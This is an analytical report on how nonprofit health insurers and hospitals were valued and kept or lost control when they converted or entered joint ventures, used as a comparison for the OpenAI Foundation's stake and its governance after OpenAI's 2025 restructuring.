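| Blackstone's overall range | $1.45–1.65 billion |
| WellPoint's final offer | $1.37 billion |

Six months earlier, Blackstone's range had been $1.35 billion to $2.25 billion. The top of the range fell partly because investors had cut their valuations of Blue Cross insurers from 17 times profit to 13. Two weeks before Blackstone's final report, Cain Brothers, the adviser to the District of Columbia, had valued CareFirst at $1.65 billion to $1.75 billion, which overlaps Blackstone's final range at only one figure. A Maryland General Assembly paper cited independent estimates of $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion. Careful appraisers can evidently differ by a few hundred million dollars on a company of this size, so a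 valuation can show that a price is far too low but can't settle a dispute over a small difference.

### California's first offers

California had already seen some very low prices. An early plan to convert Health Net, a large health maintenance organization, would have worked like a leveraged buyout, in which the new owners buy a company mostly with borrowed money. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Net's Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire*, the lender would have been the charitable foundation itself. If the business did well, the executives could sell the company or list its stock and keep most of a large gain on a small cash investment. If it defaulted, they would lose that investment, and the foundation would be left with a bad debt.

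In 1993, Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and state regulators let it do so without setting anything aside for charity. Consumer Reports' *Some Examples of Decisions by Courts and Regulators* reports that in 1994 the Department of Corporations, which then regulated health plans, decided that the transaction had failed to protect charitable assets. Blue Cross offered $100 million. The commissioner refused, hired independent consultants to value the company, and negotiated until Blue Cross agreed to give up all its assets, worth over $3.2 billion. The money and stock went to two new charities, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

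The final amount was about 32 times the first offer, a gap too large for any disagreement about discount rates to produce. Blue Cross had offered a donation, while the state wanted the whole value of the business. The subsidiary's stock probably helped the state too, because by then WellPoint had a market price. When WellPoint's shareholders approved the last step in 1996, Blue Cross held 80 million of its shares, as the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Shareholders OK Blue Cross Merger* reported. Each share brought $10 in cash and two-thirds of a share in the combined company, so Blue Cross's holding brought $800 million in cash and about 53 million new shares.

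California did very well on payment in the end, but the $3.2 billion is not evidence that the foundations could influence the insurer. Separate agreements restricted how they could vote their stock.

### Charities that settled for less

Georgia approved its Blue Cross plan's conversion in 1996 without assessing what the plan owed to charity. According to The American Prospect, a 1995 Georgia law had made conversion much easier and helped the plan argue that it owed the public nothing. Nine consumer organizations sued, and in 1998 the plan's parent, Cerulean, agreed to pay $70 million to $80 million to a new foundation. In November 2000 WellPoint announced that it would buy Cerulean, and Blackstone's tables list the price as $700 million. The settlement was about a tenth of that price, though Cerulean may have grown between 1998 and 2000.

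Competing bids can do more for a charity than an appraisal, as long as the seller hasn't agreed to terms that deter other bidders. *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004), a state-by-state history by the health advocacy group Community Catalyst, describes how Colorado's Blue Cross plan borrowed money from Anthem, an insurer that wanted to buy it. Under the loan agreement, if the plan accepted a higher bid, it would owe Anthem a $6 million fee plus half the difference between the bids. WellPoint offered $266 million, $111 million more than Anthem, but withdrew when the plan would not say whether it would enforce those terms. Another insurer then bid, and Anthem raised the sum it promised to the foundation from $140 million to $155 million. Anthem had also offered $160 million if the plan stopped considering other bids. Consumer groups argued in court that this offer proved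 the plan was worth that much, but they lost.

In Maine the dispute was over the date of the valuation. The insurance superintendent accepted a valuation of $102.5 million made in July 1999, then deducted $18.1 million for that year's losses and $3.9 million for deal costs, which left the foundation $80.5 million. Consumer groups pointed out that the plan had since gained more than 60,000 members as its competitors got into trouble. They thought Anthem was getting the new members cheaply, and the state attorney general joined them in appealing the valuation.

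### CareFirst's auction

CareFirst's auction is the best-documented case of a seller that wanted something besides money. CareFirst invited only two bidders, WellPoint and Trigon, Virginia's Blue Cross company. Trigon opened at $1.3 billion and WellPoint at $1.2 billion. CareFirst's side told WellPoint that its bid was not competitive, and WellPoint raised it to match Trigon's. Nobody asked Trigon to raise its bid, although its executives later testified that they would have done so. One of CareFirst's bankers wrote in his notes, "how do we go about not choosing highest bidder?" Steven Larsen, Maryland's insurance commissioner, concluded that CareFirst had wanted a tie on price so that it could choose on other grounds.

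Board influence was one of those grounds. A Trigon executive testified that CareFirst had let him know that seats on the combined company's board mattered more than price, and Trigon raised its offer from three seats to five. CareFirst denied suggesting any such trade. Larsen could not put a dollar figure on each seat, but he found that the emphasis on seats had lowered Trigon's bid.

The seats would have gone to CareFirst's own directors and none to the foundations due to receive the money, so this was not a charity giving up money to keep a say in its business. CareFirst's chief executive, William Jews, also wanted to run the combined company, and Trigon's refusal was a significant reason it lost. When a converting nonprofit bargains for influence, a regulator therefore has to ask who will hold it. In any case, a 2002 Maryland law ruled out influence through stock by requiring that the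 state's share of the price come in cash.

The board relied on a fairness opinion from its bankers, Credit Suisse First Boston. A full valuation, like Blackstone's, estimates what a company is worth, whereas a fairness opinion is a letter in which bankers tell a board that one particular price is fair "from a financial point of view". They do not have to say whether another buyer would pay more. The bankers had calculated values from $1.01 billion to $1.59 billion, so prices hundreds of millions of dollars apart would have fallen within that range. The board had obtained no formal valuation before the bidding, so it had no independent figure to compare with the bids.

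The bankers would earn $13 million if the sale closed and about $750,000 if it did not, and it could not close without their opinion. They answered that their reputation kept them honest. Larsen replied that a banker known for blocking managers' deals might get less work. He accepted that such fees were normal on Wall Street and that courts allowed directors to rely on opinions paid for this way. But Maryland's conversion law called for an independent expert, and he doubted that a firm with so much money at stake could be one.

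The executives' pay made matters worse. Blackstone reported that under the original terms CareFirst's managers stood to receive about $119.7 million, including $24.7 million in merger incentives. Community Catalyst's lower total, made up of $27.4 million in incentive bonuses and $47.8 million in change-of-control payments, presumably covers fewer kinds of pay. WellPoint's chief executive testified that he had objected to the bonuses but that CareFirst presented them as a condition of the sale. In January 2003 the companies dropped some of the bonuses and WellPoint raised its price by $70 million to $1.37 billion, which suggests that at least part of the bonus money had been coming out of the charity's share.

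Larsen refused the conversion on 5 March 2003. He found that the deal did not ensure fair value for the charity, and that the remaining retention bonuses broke a state ban on rewarding executives for a conversion. Under the law, either finding was enough to refuse it. WellPoint's bankers had criticized Blackstone's methods at the hearings, then admitted using the same methods for their own client.

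Larsen treated Blackstone's range as a minimum. He wrote that raising WellPoint's offer to $1.45 billion would not necessarily fix the problem, because an appraiser's formulas cannot measure what a particular buyer would pay for strategic reasons. Only a real auction can do that, and by then Anthem had bought Trigon. Community Catalyst's *Analyzing the CareFirst Decision* (2003) called the refusal an important precedent for other states. Under a later settlement, Maryland replaced some of CareFirst's directors and barred it from converting for five years.

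### Empire and who gets the money

A full price does not guarantee a well-funded foundation. New York's Empire Blue Cross and Blue Shield converted in November 2002 and listed its stock under the name WellChoice. A state law passed in January 2002 gave 95 percent of the proceeds to the state, largely to pay for raises for health care workers, and 5 percent to a new charitable foundation. Consumers Union, then the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, and other groups sued, arguing that the state had taken charitable assets. New York's highest court rejected the challenge in 2005.

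In Blackstone's tables, WellChoice's stock-market value was about $1.75 billion in February 2003. Investors set that price in an open market, so it was hard to argue that insiders had bought the company cheaply. Yet most of the value went into the state's budget. The legislature chose to fund health care workers' pay, which is arguably a public benefit, but the charity's trustees had no say in that choice.

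### The price of OpenAI

In February 2025, while OpenAI's conversion was under review, a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of the company. The board refused. Musk owned a competitor and was suing OpenAI, and he said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI stopped the conversion, so the offer may have been partly a legal tactic. It still gave the attorneys general a price for those assets from outside the company.

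The bid from Musk's group equaled about 62 percent of the $157 billion at which investors had valued OpenAI the previous October, and about a third of the $300 billion valuation that followed at the end of March. The Foundation's eventual 26 percent stake is a smaller fraction than either. But the Foundation kept control, which it would have lost to Musk's group under the bid.

The Foundation's stake at closing was based on a $500 billion valuation, at which employees had sold shares earlier that month, so it reflected a price for small lots. The Foundation's warrant is much harder to value because it requires a tenfold rise, which from that starting point would make the company worth more than $5 trillion.

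Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis as an independent adviser. The Delaware Department of Justice said it wanted the nonprofit treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. Its announcement lists the commitments the department won on control and safety but doesn't estimate what the nonprofit's interest was worth. People outside the review can't redo Moelis's calculations as they can Blackstone's in the CareFirst case, where Maryland put its expert reports and hearing transcripts online.

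Those sums would matter most for the nonprofit's old claim to the profits above the caps, which is worth nothing in most futures and an enormous amount in a few. Suppose, with invented figures, that the caps added up to $1 trillion and OpenAI ends up worth either $500 billion or $10 trillion. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would get nothing in the first case and $9 trillion in the second. With 26 percent of ordinary stock, it would get $130 billion in the first case and $2.6 trillion in the second.

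If the larger outcome has a 1 percent chance, the old claim is worth $90 billion on average and the new stock about $155 billion, so the charity gained from the exchange. At a 10 percent chance, the old claim is worth $900 billion and the stock $377 billion, so the charity lost more than half the claim's value. The two are worth the same at about 2 percent. The warrant raises that break-even point because it pays out when the company becomes very large.

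The fairness of the exchange therefore depends on how likely OpenAI is to become one of the most valuable companies ever. OpenAI set the caps in 2019 because it took that possibility seriously. Altman's reason for dropping them was that several companies might now build AGI, which implies that any one of them is less likely to capture so much of the value. He may be right, but he was speaking for a company whose investors wanted the caps gone.

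The Foundation was owed a premium only if it gave up control. Critics who call its control illusory are therefore also implying that the charity gave up a valuable asset without being paid for it. At the 20 to 30 percent premium that Blackstone used for insurers, control of a $500 billion company would be worth $100 billion to $150 billion, about as much as the Foundation's whole stake. But premiums for insurers may be a poor guide to AI companies, and no buyer has tested the price of control at this company since the board turned Musk away.

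The coalition Eyes on OpenAI wanted the states to make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to an independent nonprofit. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that its model was Blue Cross of California. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a coalition member, objected to the same people sitting on both boards and saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest". An independent foundation would have removed many of those conflicts. But the Blue Cross precedent was about compensating a charity. Its two foundations became grant makers, and a foundation set up the same way at OpenAI would have had no safety committee with power to halt a release. The states chose to keep the charity in charge, despite the resulting conflicts.

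A published valuation would show whether the Foundation received a fair exchange in October 2025. It could not show whether the Foundation changes any of the company's decisions, because a control premium is the price of the power to run a company, and an owner can hold that power for years without using it. The estimate would matter a great deal if the Foundation's board agreed to give up its Class N shares. At the reported valuation of $1.25 trillion and a premium of 20 to 30 percent, directors who surrendered the shares for nothing would be giving away $250 billion to $375 billion.

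## Insurers whose conversion foundations held their stock

Several Blue Cross plans paid for their conversions in stock, and the foundations that received it often held far more than half. Foundations held 80 percent of the shares WellPoint issued in its conversion in California, 80.1 percent of RightCHOICE in Missouri and about 95 percent of WellChoice in New York. Stakes this large would let a shareholder choose the directors of an ordinary company, but each foundation signed agreements under which it kept the financial value of its shares and gave up its say over most of the votes, usually to a trustee.

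### A voting trust, step by step

In a voting trust, the trustee becomes the registered holder of the shares and votes them, while the original owner keeps the dividends and the proceeds of any sale.

On 30 November 2000 the Missouri Foundation for Health received 14,962,500 shares, or four-fifths, of RightCHOICE, the company that had taken over the state's Blue Cross plan. Under RightCHOICE Managed Care's *Voting Trust and Divestiture Agreement* (2000), the foundation could cast only just under 5 percent of the company's votes itself. It deposited its other 14,029,536 shares with Wilmington Trust Company, a Delaware bank.

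The bank charged $7,500 to start and $10,000 a year after that. These fees were low for voting three-quarters of a company's shares, but the bank had almost nothing to decide. In board elections, it had to vote for every nominee approved by an "Independent Board Majority". WellPoint Health Networks' *Voting Trust Agreement* (2002), a later agreement with the same foundation, defines this as a majority of the independent directors and a majority of the whole board. No one the foundation had put forward could count as independent.

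Unless such a majority agreed otherwise, the bank also had to "vote against removal of any director" and against any change to the charter or bylaws. It voted as the board recommended on nearly everything else.

These rules silenced the foundation and made RightCHOICE's managers safer than they would have been with no large shareholder. The directors picked the nominees, and the trustee then cast about 75 percent of all votes for them, so the board would have won by three to one even if every other share had gone to a rival slate.

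California's earlier trust was more neutral than Missouri's. The trustee still had to back the company's nominees for the board, but under the California HealthCare Foundation's *Amended and Restated Voting Trust Agreement* (1997) it voted on most other matters "in the identical proportions" as the remaining shareholders, so its votes did not change the result. The foundation could also dismiss its trustee, a power that belonged to the company in Missouri. California's trust also held fewer of the shares at first, because the foundation had to deposit only those above 50 percent of the company's votes. A separate voting agreement set rules for voting most of the rest.

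The Missouri foundation did keep one important vote. If the board approved a merger that would leave RightCHOICE's shareholders with less than 50.1 percent of the combined company, the trustee had to vote the deposited shares "as directed by the Beneficiary", meaning the foundation. For example, if RightCHOICE merged with a company of the same size and its shareholders received half of the combined company, the foundation could vote all its shares as it liked. If they received 60 percent because RightCHOICE was buying a smaller company, the trustee would follow the board.

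Even this vote came only after the directors had agreed to a deal. The foundation promised not to look for a buyer, buy more shares, propose directors or encourage anyone else to propose them. It could not join a lawsuit challenging these rules. It did have rights suited to a shareholder that expects to sell and wants a good price. It could join a lawsuit arguing that the board should seek offers for the company, and while it held at least 20 percent of the stock, the company had to consult it before inviting a takeover.

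The foundation had to sell enough stock to bring its stake below 50 percent within three years and below 20 percent within five. If the number of shares stayed the same, it would have to sell about 5.6 million of its 15 million shares to meet the first deadline. The agreement allowed extra time for periods when the company could not register shares for sale. The Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, the national body that licenses the brand, had to consent to any further extension and had "sole and absolute authority and discretion" to refuse.

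Shares that the foundation still held after a deadline became "Delinquent Shares". The company would arrange their sale and pass on the money, and the foundation could not complain that a better-timed sale would have raised more. Until the sale, the trustee would vote them on any merger "in the exact proportion" that shares outside the trust were voted, so the foundation lost its own merger vote on them. The trust could end only when the foundation's stake fell below 5 percent.

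### Why the association wanted these rules

The association owns the names "Blue Cross" and "Blue Shield" but not the insurers, and an insurer that breaks the terms of its license can lose the names. Even before the association admitted for-profit members, its standards barred a plan from having a board controlled by a special interest or letting an outsider take control. A nonprofit could meet those standards easily because it has no shares, but a listed company could promise the same only if it limited who could buy its stock.

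WellPoint's charter therefore capped each shareholder at just under 5 percent of the votes. In June 1998 the company and the association raised the cap to just under 10 percent for institutional investors such as mutual funds. Any shares above the cap passed automatically to an escrow agent, who would sell them and return what was left of the money.

A foundation that received most of a company's stock exceeded this cap from the first day, so it needed a waiver, which the association granted only on condition of a voting trust. The Missouri and New York agreements both describe the rules as intended "to enable the Company to remain independent of the Beneficiary", or, in New York, of the fund that took the foundation's place. Reed & Davidson, a law firm acting for WellPoint's political action committee, told the Federal Election Commission that the provisions served mainly to diminish the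 California foundation's influence and to stop other special interests, such as health care providers, from gaining control (*WellPoint Health Networks "WELLPAC"*, 1999).

The firm was trying to persuade the commission that the association did not control WellPoint, so it had a reason to present the rules as aimed at somebody else. But the text of the trusts supports the firm's description. The trustee's instructions cover how to vote the foundation's shares and give the association no say in choosing directors.

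The foundations also had a reason to agree, since as majority owners they would have lost more than anyone if the company lost the brand. The Missouri foundation gave up votes to protect the price of its stock. It stated in the agreement that it wanted its investment "to be as valuable as possible" and that the license would help.

### The four shareholdings

| Foundation | Company | Stake at the start | What followed |
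|---|---|---|---|
| California HealthCare Foundation | WellPoint | 80% (1996) | 43% (June 1997), 25.6% (June 1998), 6.7% (November 1999) |
| Missouri Foundation for Health | RightCHOICE | 80.1% (November 2000) | About 57% (May 2001), then exchanged in a merger with WellPoint (January 2002) |
| New York Public Asset Fund | WellChoice | About 95% (November 2002) | Had to fall below 50%, 20% and 5% within three, five and ten years |
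| Wisconsin's foundation | Cobalt | A majority (2001) | WellPoint bought Cobalt (2003) |

The California foundation, which received its stock after the long fight over price, sold faster than it had to. According to Reed & Davidson, it could keep more than 5 percent of WellPoint as long as it put the excess in the voting trust. But it sold shares in several public offerings, and within about three and a half years its stake was down to 6.7 percent. It kept 20 percent of the proceeds and passed the rest to its sister charity, the California Endowment.

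Some influence also ran from the insurer to the foundation. For a set period, most directors of the California foundation, which owned most of WellPoint, had to be former directors of WellPoint's predecessor, Blue Cross of California. After that, at least half had to be. The OpenAI Foundation's board has a similar overlap with the company's, though its members sit on both boards at the same time.

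Missouri's foundation sold 3.85 million RightCHOICE shares in May 2001, six months after the conversion. That October, RightCHOICE agreed to merge with WellPoint. When the merger closed at the end of January 2002, the foundation exchanged its remaining 11.1 million shares and received up to 6.85 million WellPoint shares. A new agreement gave it one year to reduce its stake in WellPoint below 5 percent.

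New York gave its stock to a state body, the Public Asset Fund, which held 78,185,000 shares, worth about $1.95 billion at the offering price of $25. By June 2004 the price had reached $41, so a share the Fund had kept was worth 64 percent more than one sold at the offering.

WellChoice's *Voting Trust and Divestiture Agreement* (2002) was somewhat more favorable to the foundation than Missouri's. The Fund could suggest three people for one board seat, whereas an ordinary owner of 95 percent of the stock could have filled every seat. The directors would nominate one of the three, or could reject them all as not reasonably acceptable and ask for more names. The Fund had this right for at most five years. The chosen director owed the same duties to every shareholder, but could brief the Fund's board in confidence once a quarter while the Fund held at least 20 percent of the stock. The trustee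 also voted the Fund's shares on employee pay plans in the same proportions as outside shareholders, excluding directors and officers, so that managers could not use those shares to approve their own stock awards.

Wisconsin's plan became part of a listed company, Cobalt, in 2001, and a new foundation meant to support the state's two medical schools received most of the stock. WellPoint bought Cobalt in 2003 and New York's WellChoice at the end of 2005. In Missouri, Wisconsin and New York, the charity's large holding ended in a sale to WellPoint.

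### Signs of influence

The Missouri merger is the clearest case in which a foundation's equity mattered. Delaware law requires a majority of all of a company's shares to approve a merger, and RightCHOICE's other shareholders together held only about 43 percent. The merger therefore needed the foundation's votes, and the foundation was free to vote its whole 57 percent for or against it.

But the foundation supported a merger that the directors had already agreed to, so this isn't evidence that it steered the company. It may have gotten a better price by making clear what it would accept. Outsiders couldn't easily tell, because the company and the foundation had to keep the foundation's communications with the board confidential.

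Neither the agreements nor Alaska's findings on Premera, which compare it with several earlier conversions, describe a foundation that changed an insurer's premiums, coverage or management. This is only weak evidence that it never happened, since agreements signed at the start can't show what came later and private talks are rarely recorded. The rules are stronger evidence. Under them, a foundation that wanted lower premiums for poor families could not nominate a director who agreed, vote the deposited shares for one, or call a special meeting through the trustee. It could write to the board, and in New York it could vote its own 5 percent and publicly give its reasons.

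### Premera

Premera, which ran the Blue Cross plans of Washington and Alaska, had more than 1.4 million customers when it told regulators in May 2002 that it wanted to become a for-profit company. Its case shows how a company can add its own restrictions to the association's.

Premera first planned to put its stock in a single nonprofit called the Foundation Shareholder. Community Catalyst pointed out that the company did not explain how it would value the stock, or whether the value would include the Blue Cross name and Premera's contracts with doctors. Washington's attorney general also objected to how much control Premera would have over the foundation. In February 2004 Premera proposed two foundations instead, one for each state, and promised that they would be fully independent of the company (Fetters 2004, *Premera addresses for-profit concerns*).

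The two foundations would own all of the new company's initial stock. Premera's chief executive, Gubby Barlow, had told a public meeting in Alaska that this avoided the valuation disputes of earlier conversions, because all the stock reflected "the full worth of the company". This is a fair point about price, since nobody has to estimate what the shares are worth if a charity gets all of them. But it matters less if the company also decides when the charity can sell its shares and how the charity votes them.

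Premera thought it could attach such conditions because, in its view, it was not a charity and owed the public nothing. It had never asked for donations or given free care. One witness compared its offer to the gift of a house with a mortgage on it. Alaska's insurance director partly agreed with Premera. According to the Alaska Division of Insurance's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Final Order*, she could not conclude that a charitable trust covered its assets. But Premera's own articles required its remaining assets to go to nonprofits with similar purposes upon dissolution, and she held it to that.

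The association had told Premera which terms it would not change. Together, the foundations could own no more than 80 percent of the stock one year after the public offering, 50 percent after three years, 20 percent after five and 5 percent after ten. They would have a free vote on a change of control, with the same 50.1 percent test as in Missouri, and their right to suggest directors would end after five years or when their stake fell to 5 percent. Premera's corrected documents also gave them a free vote on changes to its stock-pay plan that would take effect within three years of the offering.

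The states' consultants wanted each foundation to have all the rights a single foundation would have had. If each could hold almost 5 percent outside the trust, for example, the two would control nearly 10 percent of the votes instead of sharing less than 5. Premera took the request to a committee of the association. The committee agreed to recommend a director for each foundation and to consider separate sale schedules within the same overall limits, but rejected the rest.

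Premera's chief financial officer admitted that the company had added other restrictions that the association did not require. The director wanted the following changed before she would approve the plan:

- Premera could veto every person whom the Alaska foundation proposed for the board.
- The foundation's director could talk to the foundation only under Premera's internal rules.
- When the foundation started a sale of its shares, it would not control the price, the size of the offering or the bankers' commissions.
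- The company's insider-trading policy could stop the foundation from selling during certain periods.
- Premera's grant agreement contained terms on how the foundation would spend its money, make grants and report on them.

Premera's advisers argued that restrictions could make the stock more valuable, because investors would know that the shares would be sold in an orderly way and that "philanthropic organizations will not be interfering in the management of an insurance company". The director accepted the limits that protected the Blue Cross license but found that some that Premera had added unfairly reduced the foundation's independence. She reasoned that the public would benefit if the foundation got as much as it could for its shares, so anything that hindered this was against the public interest.

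Washington's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, refused Premera's conversion on 15 July 2004, after his staff had recommended either refusal or approval with conditions. Premera was a Washington company, so it could not convert without his approval. Alaska's director also refused the conversion ten days later, because Premera had not withdrawn its application. Unlike Kreidler, she thought conditions could fix the problems.

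The foundation's rights were only one of her concerns. Premera had about 70 percent of Alaska's health insurance market, and the state's consultants expected the conversion to raise premiums by 2 to 5 percent over time. Premera could name no definite benefit to Alaskans in return. It planned at first to put the money from the stock offering into bonds paying 3 to 4 percent. The two states also had not agreed on how to divide the stock. Premera had suggested 10 percent for Alaska, or about $60 million if the company was worth $600 million, while Alaska's consultants suggested 24 to 28 percent.

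Her remedies are a good guide to what a regulator expected of a foundation that owned stock. She wanted the Alaska foundation to choose its own candidates for the board and get a good price for its shares. She did not ask for it to have a say over premiums, relying instead on Premera's promises to the state, including a three-year limit on passing conversion costs to customers and five years of continued rate review. If she had expected the foundation to protect policyholders as a shareholder, she would have had more reason to challenge the voting trust.

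### How far the insurers are a guide to OpenAI

One objection to the comparison is that OpenAI has no equivalent of the Blue Cross association, which set the sale deadlines. OpenAI doesn't license its name from a body that could take it away, so no outsider can require the OpenAI Foundation to give up its votes as a condition of OpenAI staying in business. On this view, the insurers' foundations lost their influence because of an unusual feature of American health insurance.

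Premera weakens this objection because the company asked for more restrictions than the association did. Its managers wanted a shareholder that would not interfere, and its bankers had a financial argument for one. Neither reason depends on a brand license. The association's rules probably explain why every foundation had a voting trust, but not why a company would want a veto over its largest shareholder's nominees.

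The duty to diversify could also lead a foundation to sell its stock. California's foundation sold most of its stock even though it could have kept it in the trust. Trustees do this when they think it imprudent to keep a charity's wealth in one company, and the OpenAI Foundation's trustees could come to the same view. But California's foundation lost few votes it could cast freely, since its agreements with WellPoint and the trustee already fixed how to vote most of its shares. Its sales are therefore weak evidence of what a charity would do if selling meant giving up real control. The OpenAI Foundation would keep its right to appoint directors even if it sold its ordinary stock.

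The insurers' foundations also existed to make health grants, and their agreements gave them no duty to supervise the companies whose stock they held. The OpenAI Foundation has a safety committee and a mission that covers the company's main product, so it has more reason to use its votes and less reason to trade them for a higher share price.

None of these foundations had the right to appoint a board, so the insurers are a poor test of whether Class N shares work. They are more useful for judging how much control ordinary equity gives without that right. Foundations that owned 80 or 95 percent of an insurer got a say over its sale and at most one board seat. If the OpenAI Foundation gave up its Class N shares, it would own about a fifth of the company, and the other shareholders could outvote it even without a voting trust.

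Premera's bankers told regulators that investors would pay more for an insurer whose charitable owner could not interfere, and the charity would gain most from the higher price because it held the stock. Bankers could make the same case to the OpenAI Foundation when OpenAI prepares its stock listing, because the foundation's ordinary shares would also rise in value if investors paid more for a company with a weaker safety committee.

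## Hospitals in which the nonprofit stayed on as part-owner

The insurers' foundations owned most of the stock but signed away most of the votes. In the 1990s, some nonprofits instead put their hospitals into joint ventures with for-profit chains, keeping up to half of the equity, seats on the board and reserved powers. This gave them some means of steering a business that someone else ran day to day. Two of them had to argue in court that they still controlled the business, because their tax exemption was at stake.

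### Why the tax authority asks who is in control

A charity pays no income tax as long as it operates exclusively for charitable purposes, and courts read "exclusively" as "primarily". Tax law generally treats what a partnership does as the partners' own activity. If a charity puts its only hospital into a partnership, its exemption therefore depends on how the partnership runs the hospital, even if the charity spends its share of the profits on good causes.

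In *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used two hypothetical hospitals to set out its test for whether a nonprofit in a joint venture keeps its tax exemption. Each hospital transfers all its assets to a company it owns jointly with a for-profit chain and plans to spend its income from that company on health grants, but only one keeps its exemption.

The successful charity chooses three of the company's five directors, all of them community leaders with no business ties to the hospital. A majority of the board must approve budgets, top executives, changes in services and the renewal of the manager's contract. The manager is unrelated to either owner. If profit and the community's health conflict, the directors must put health first "without regard to the consequences for maximizing profitability". OpenAI's mission-only clause is very similar, but it covers only safety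 and security.

The unsuccessful charity chooses three of six directors, and no clause puts its mission first. The board has no say over changes in services. A subsidiary of the chain manages the hospital and can renew its own contract, and the two top executives used to work for the chain. The IRS objected that the charity could not start a new program without the vote of at least one director chosen by the chain, and that the charity's directors would get most of their information from executives with ties to the chain.

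The test is whether a charity can keep a business to its purpose. A charity could pass without ever changing a decision, so passing is weak evidence of steering. The test probably does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, because OpenAI Group is a corporation, and tax law does not normally treat a corporation's business as its shareholders' own. It is still the most careful attempt by American officials to decide which powers amount to control.

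### Redlands and the power to say no

*Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (Thornton, 1999) is a Tax Court ruling on a surgery center two blocks from a nonprofit hospital in California. In 1990 the hospital's nonprofit parent and Surgical Care Affiliates (SCA), a publicly traded chain, formed a partnership to buy 61 percent of the center from its doctors. The parent put in $1.1 million, most of it borrowed from SCA, and received 46 percent of the partnership's profits, or about 28 percent of the center's.

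Each partner chose two of the partnership's four managing directors. An SCA subsidiary ran the center for 6 percent of gross revenue, under a contract that one SCA official had signed for both sides. The contract lasted at least 15 years, and only the subsidiary could extend it by another ten. Even if the subsidiary broke the contract, the nonprofit could not dismiss it without the vote of a director SCA had chosen.

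Redlands argued that the court should look at what the center did, regardless of who controlled it. Thornton rejected this argument, and the center's conduct would have done little to help Redlands anyway. The center gave no free care, and patients on Medi-Cal, California's health program for the poor, accounted for 0.8 percent of its procedures at the end of 1993. The nonprofit was also supposed to supervise the quality of care under a separate agreement, which lapsed after one year. The partners had promised to negotiate a new one, but nothing in the record suggests that they did. Redlands's lawyers said they learned of the lapse in 1998, about seven years after it happened.

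The nonprofit did use its power to block. According to a former president of the hospital, SCA wanted the center to start removing gallbladders without an overnight stay, and the managing directors refused. If so, the nonprofit steered the center against its partner's wishes. But the evidence is mixed, because a letter from the accounting firm Ernst & Young named the same operation as one the hospital was teaching to the center's surgeons. The refusal may also have had little to do with charity. The partnership agreement let the hospital go on offering outpatient operations not on the center's approved list, so each refusal protected the hospital's own income.

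This veto was unusually strong because a tie was final. On most other questions, either partner could send a deadlock to three arbitrators, who had no duty to consider charity. If the directors tied on an operation that was already available in California but not on the list, the center could not perform it, so the nonprofit could block it with only its own two votes.

Thornton held that the nonprofit's power to stop the center from expanding did not give it control over how the center ran its existing business. The nonprofit could not make the center treat more poor patients, change its prices or respond to a new need in the town. Redlands pointed out that neither partner had ever gone to arbitration. Thornton replied that the record did not show whether this was because their aims were closely aligned or for some other reason. A federal appeals court upheld his decision in 2001. Outsiders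 who see no open conflict between the OpenAI Foundation and the company face the same difficulty in explaining why.

### St. David's and the power to dismiss

In 1996, St. David's, a hospital nonprofit in Austin, Texas, was under financial pressure and contributed all its hospitals to a partnership with Columbia/HCA, now HCA, a chain of about 180 hospitals that wanted to enter central Austin. St. David's received 45.9 percent of the partnership and HCA 54.1 percent, according to Mondaq's *Federal Jury Issues Taxpayer Favored Ruling in Whole Hospital Joint Venture*. After an audit in 1998, the IRS withdrew St. David's tax exemption. St. David's paid the tax under protest and sued for a refund.

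St. David's, the charity, won at first. The trial judge thought the partnership agreement gave it "exceptional protections," including the right to appoint the board's chair, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Court Reverses IRS on Hospital Joint Venture* reported. The government appealed, and the appeals court sent the case back for trial because the facts about control were in dispute. Garza (2003) wrote the court's opinion, *St. David's Health Care System v. United States of America*, which examined the charity's powers one at a time.

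Each partner appointed half of the board, and a measure needed a majority of each half. St. David's could therefore block anything that came before the board, but it could not adopt anything without HCA's appointees. The board dealt only with large matters such as budgets, asset sales and heavy borrowing. Most decisions about running the hospitals never reached it, so St. David's could not veto them. Garza did not see what the right to appoint the chair added, because the chair could not act without the rest of the board.

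The power over the chief executive looked stronger, because either partner could dismiss that person without the other's consent. Garza doubted its value because the charity had not enforced a rule in the partnership agreement that the chief executive give the board a yearly report on charity care, meaning free or cheap treatment for people who cannot pay. No report seems to have existed for 1996, or for any year until the IRS audit began, and St. David's did not claim to have punished the chief executive for this.

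The power to dismiss the chief executive is also mostly a power to block. St. David's could remove a chief executive it distrusted, but under the agreement the board hired the replacement, and HCA had its own veto on the board, so St. David's could not install its preferred successor without HCA's consent.

Galen, an HCA subsidiary, managed the hospitals under a contract that ran until 2050. Its fee included 1 percent of net revenue. St. David's could cancel the contract on its own if Galen did something likely to endanger the charity's tax exemption. Garza thought this gave St. David's some real authority, but he wondered whether it would cancel without HCA's agreement and whether it could get a better manager if it did. St. David's also said it could sue Galen for neglecting the charity's standards, but Garza doubted that it would go to court over each decision it disliked.

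As a last resort, the charity, St. David's, could dissolve the partnership, but only if a change in the law threatened its tax exemption and a lawyer acceptable to both sides advised it. After a dissolution, neither partner could compete in Austin for two years. HCA would still have had its hospitals elsewhere, but St. David's worked only in Austin and would in effect have ceased to exist, so HCA had little reason to fear the threat.

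Garza traced these weak terms to the original negotiations, in which St. David's needed a partner to survive and HCA only wanted a new market. OpenAI's nonprofit also converted because its business needed capital, but two attorneys general bargained on the charity's behalf.

On 4 March 2004 a jury decided that St. David's had kept its tax exemption. The jury gave no reasons, so nobody can tell which of St. David's powers persuaded it. The government dropped its appeal that June. St. David's chief executive said that losing could have cost nearly $40 million, according to *U.S. won't appeal jury verdict in St. David's case* (2004). The verdict shows that a charity with half the board seats can win such a case, but it doesn't set a precedent.

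| | IRS example that passed | IRS example that failed | Redlands | St. David's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats, charity to chain | 3 to 2 | 3 to 3 | 2 to 2 | Equal |
| Charitable duty in the documents | Yes, ahead of profit | No | No | Yes, on the manager |
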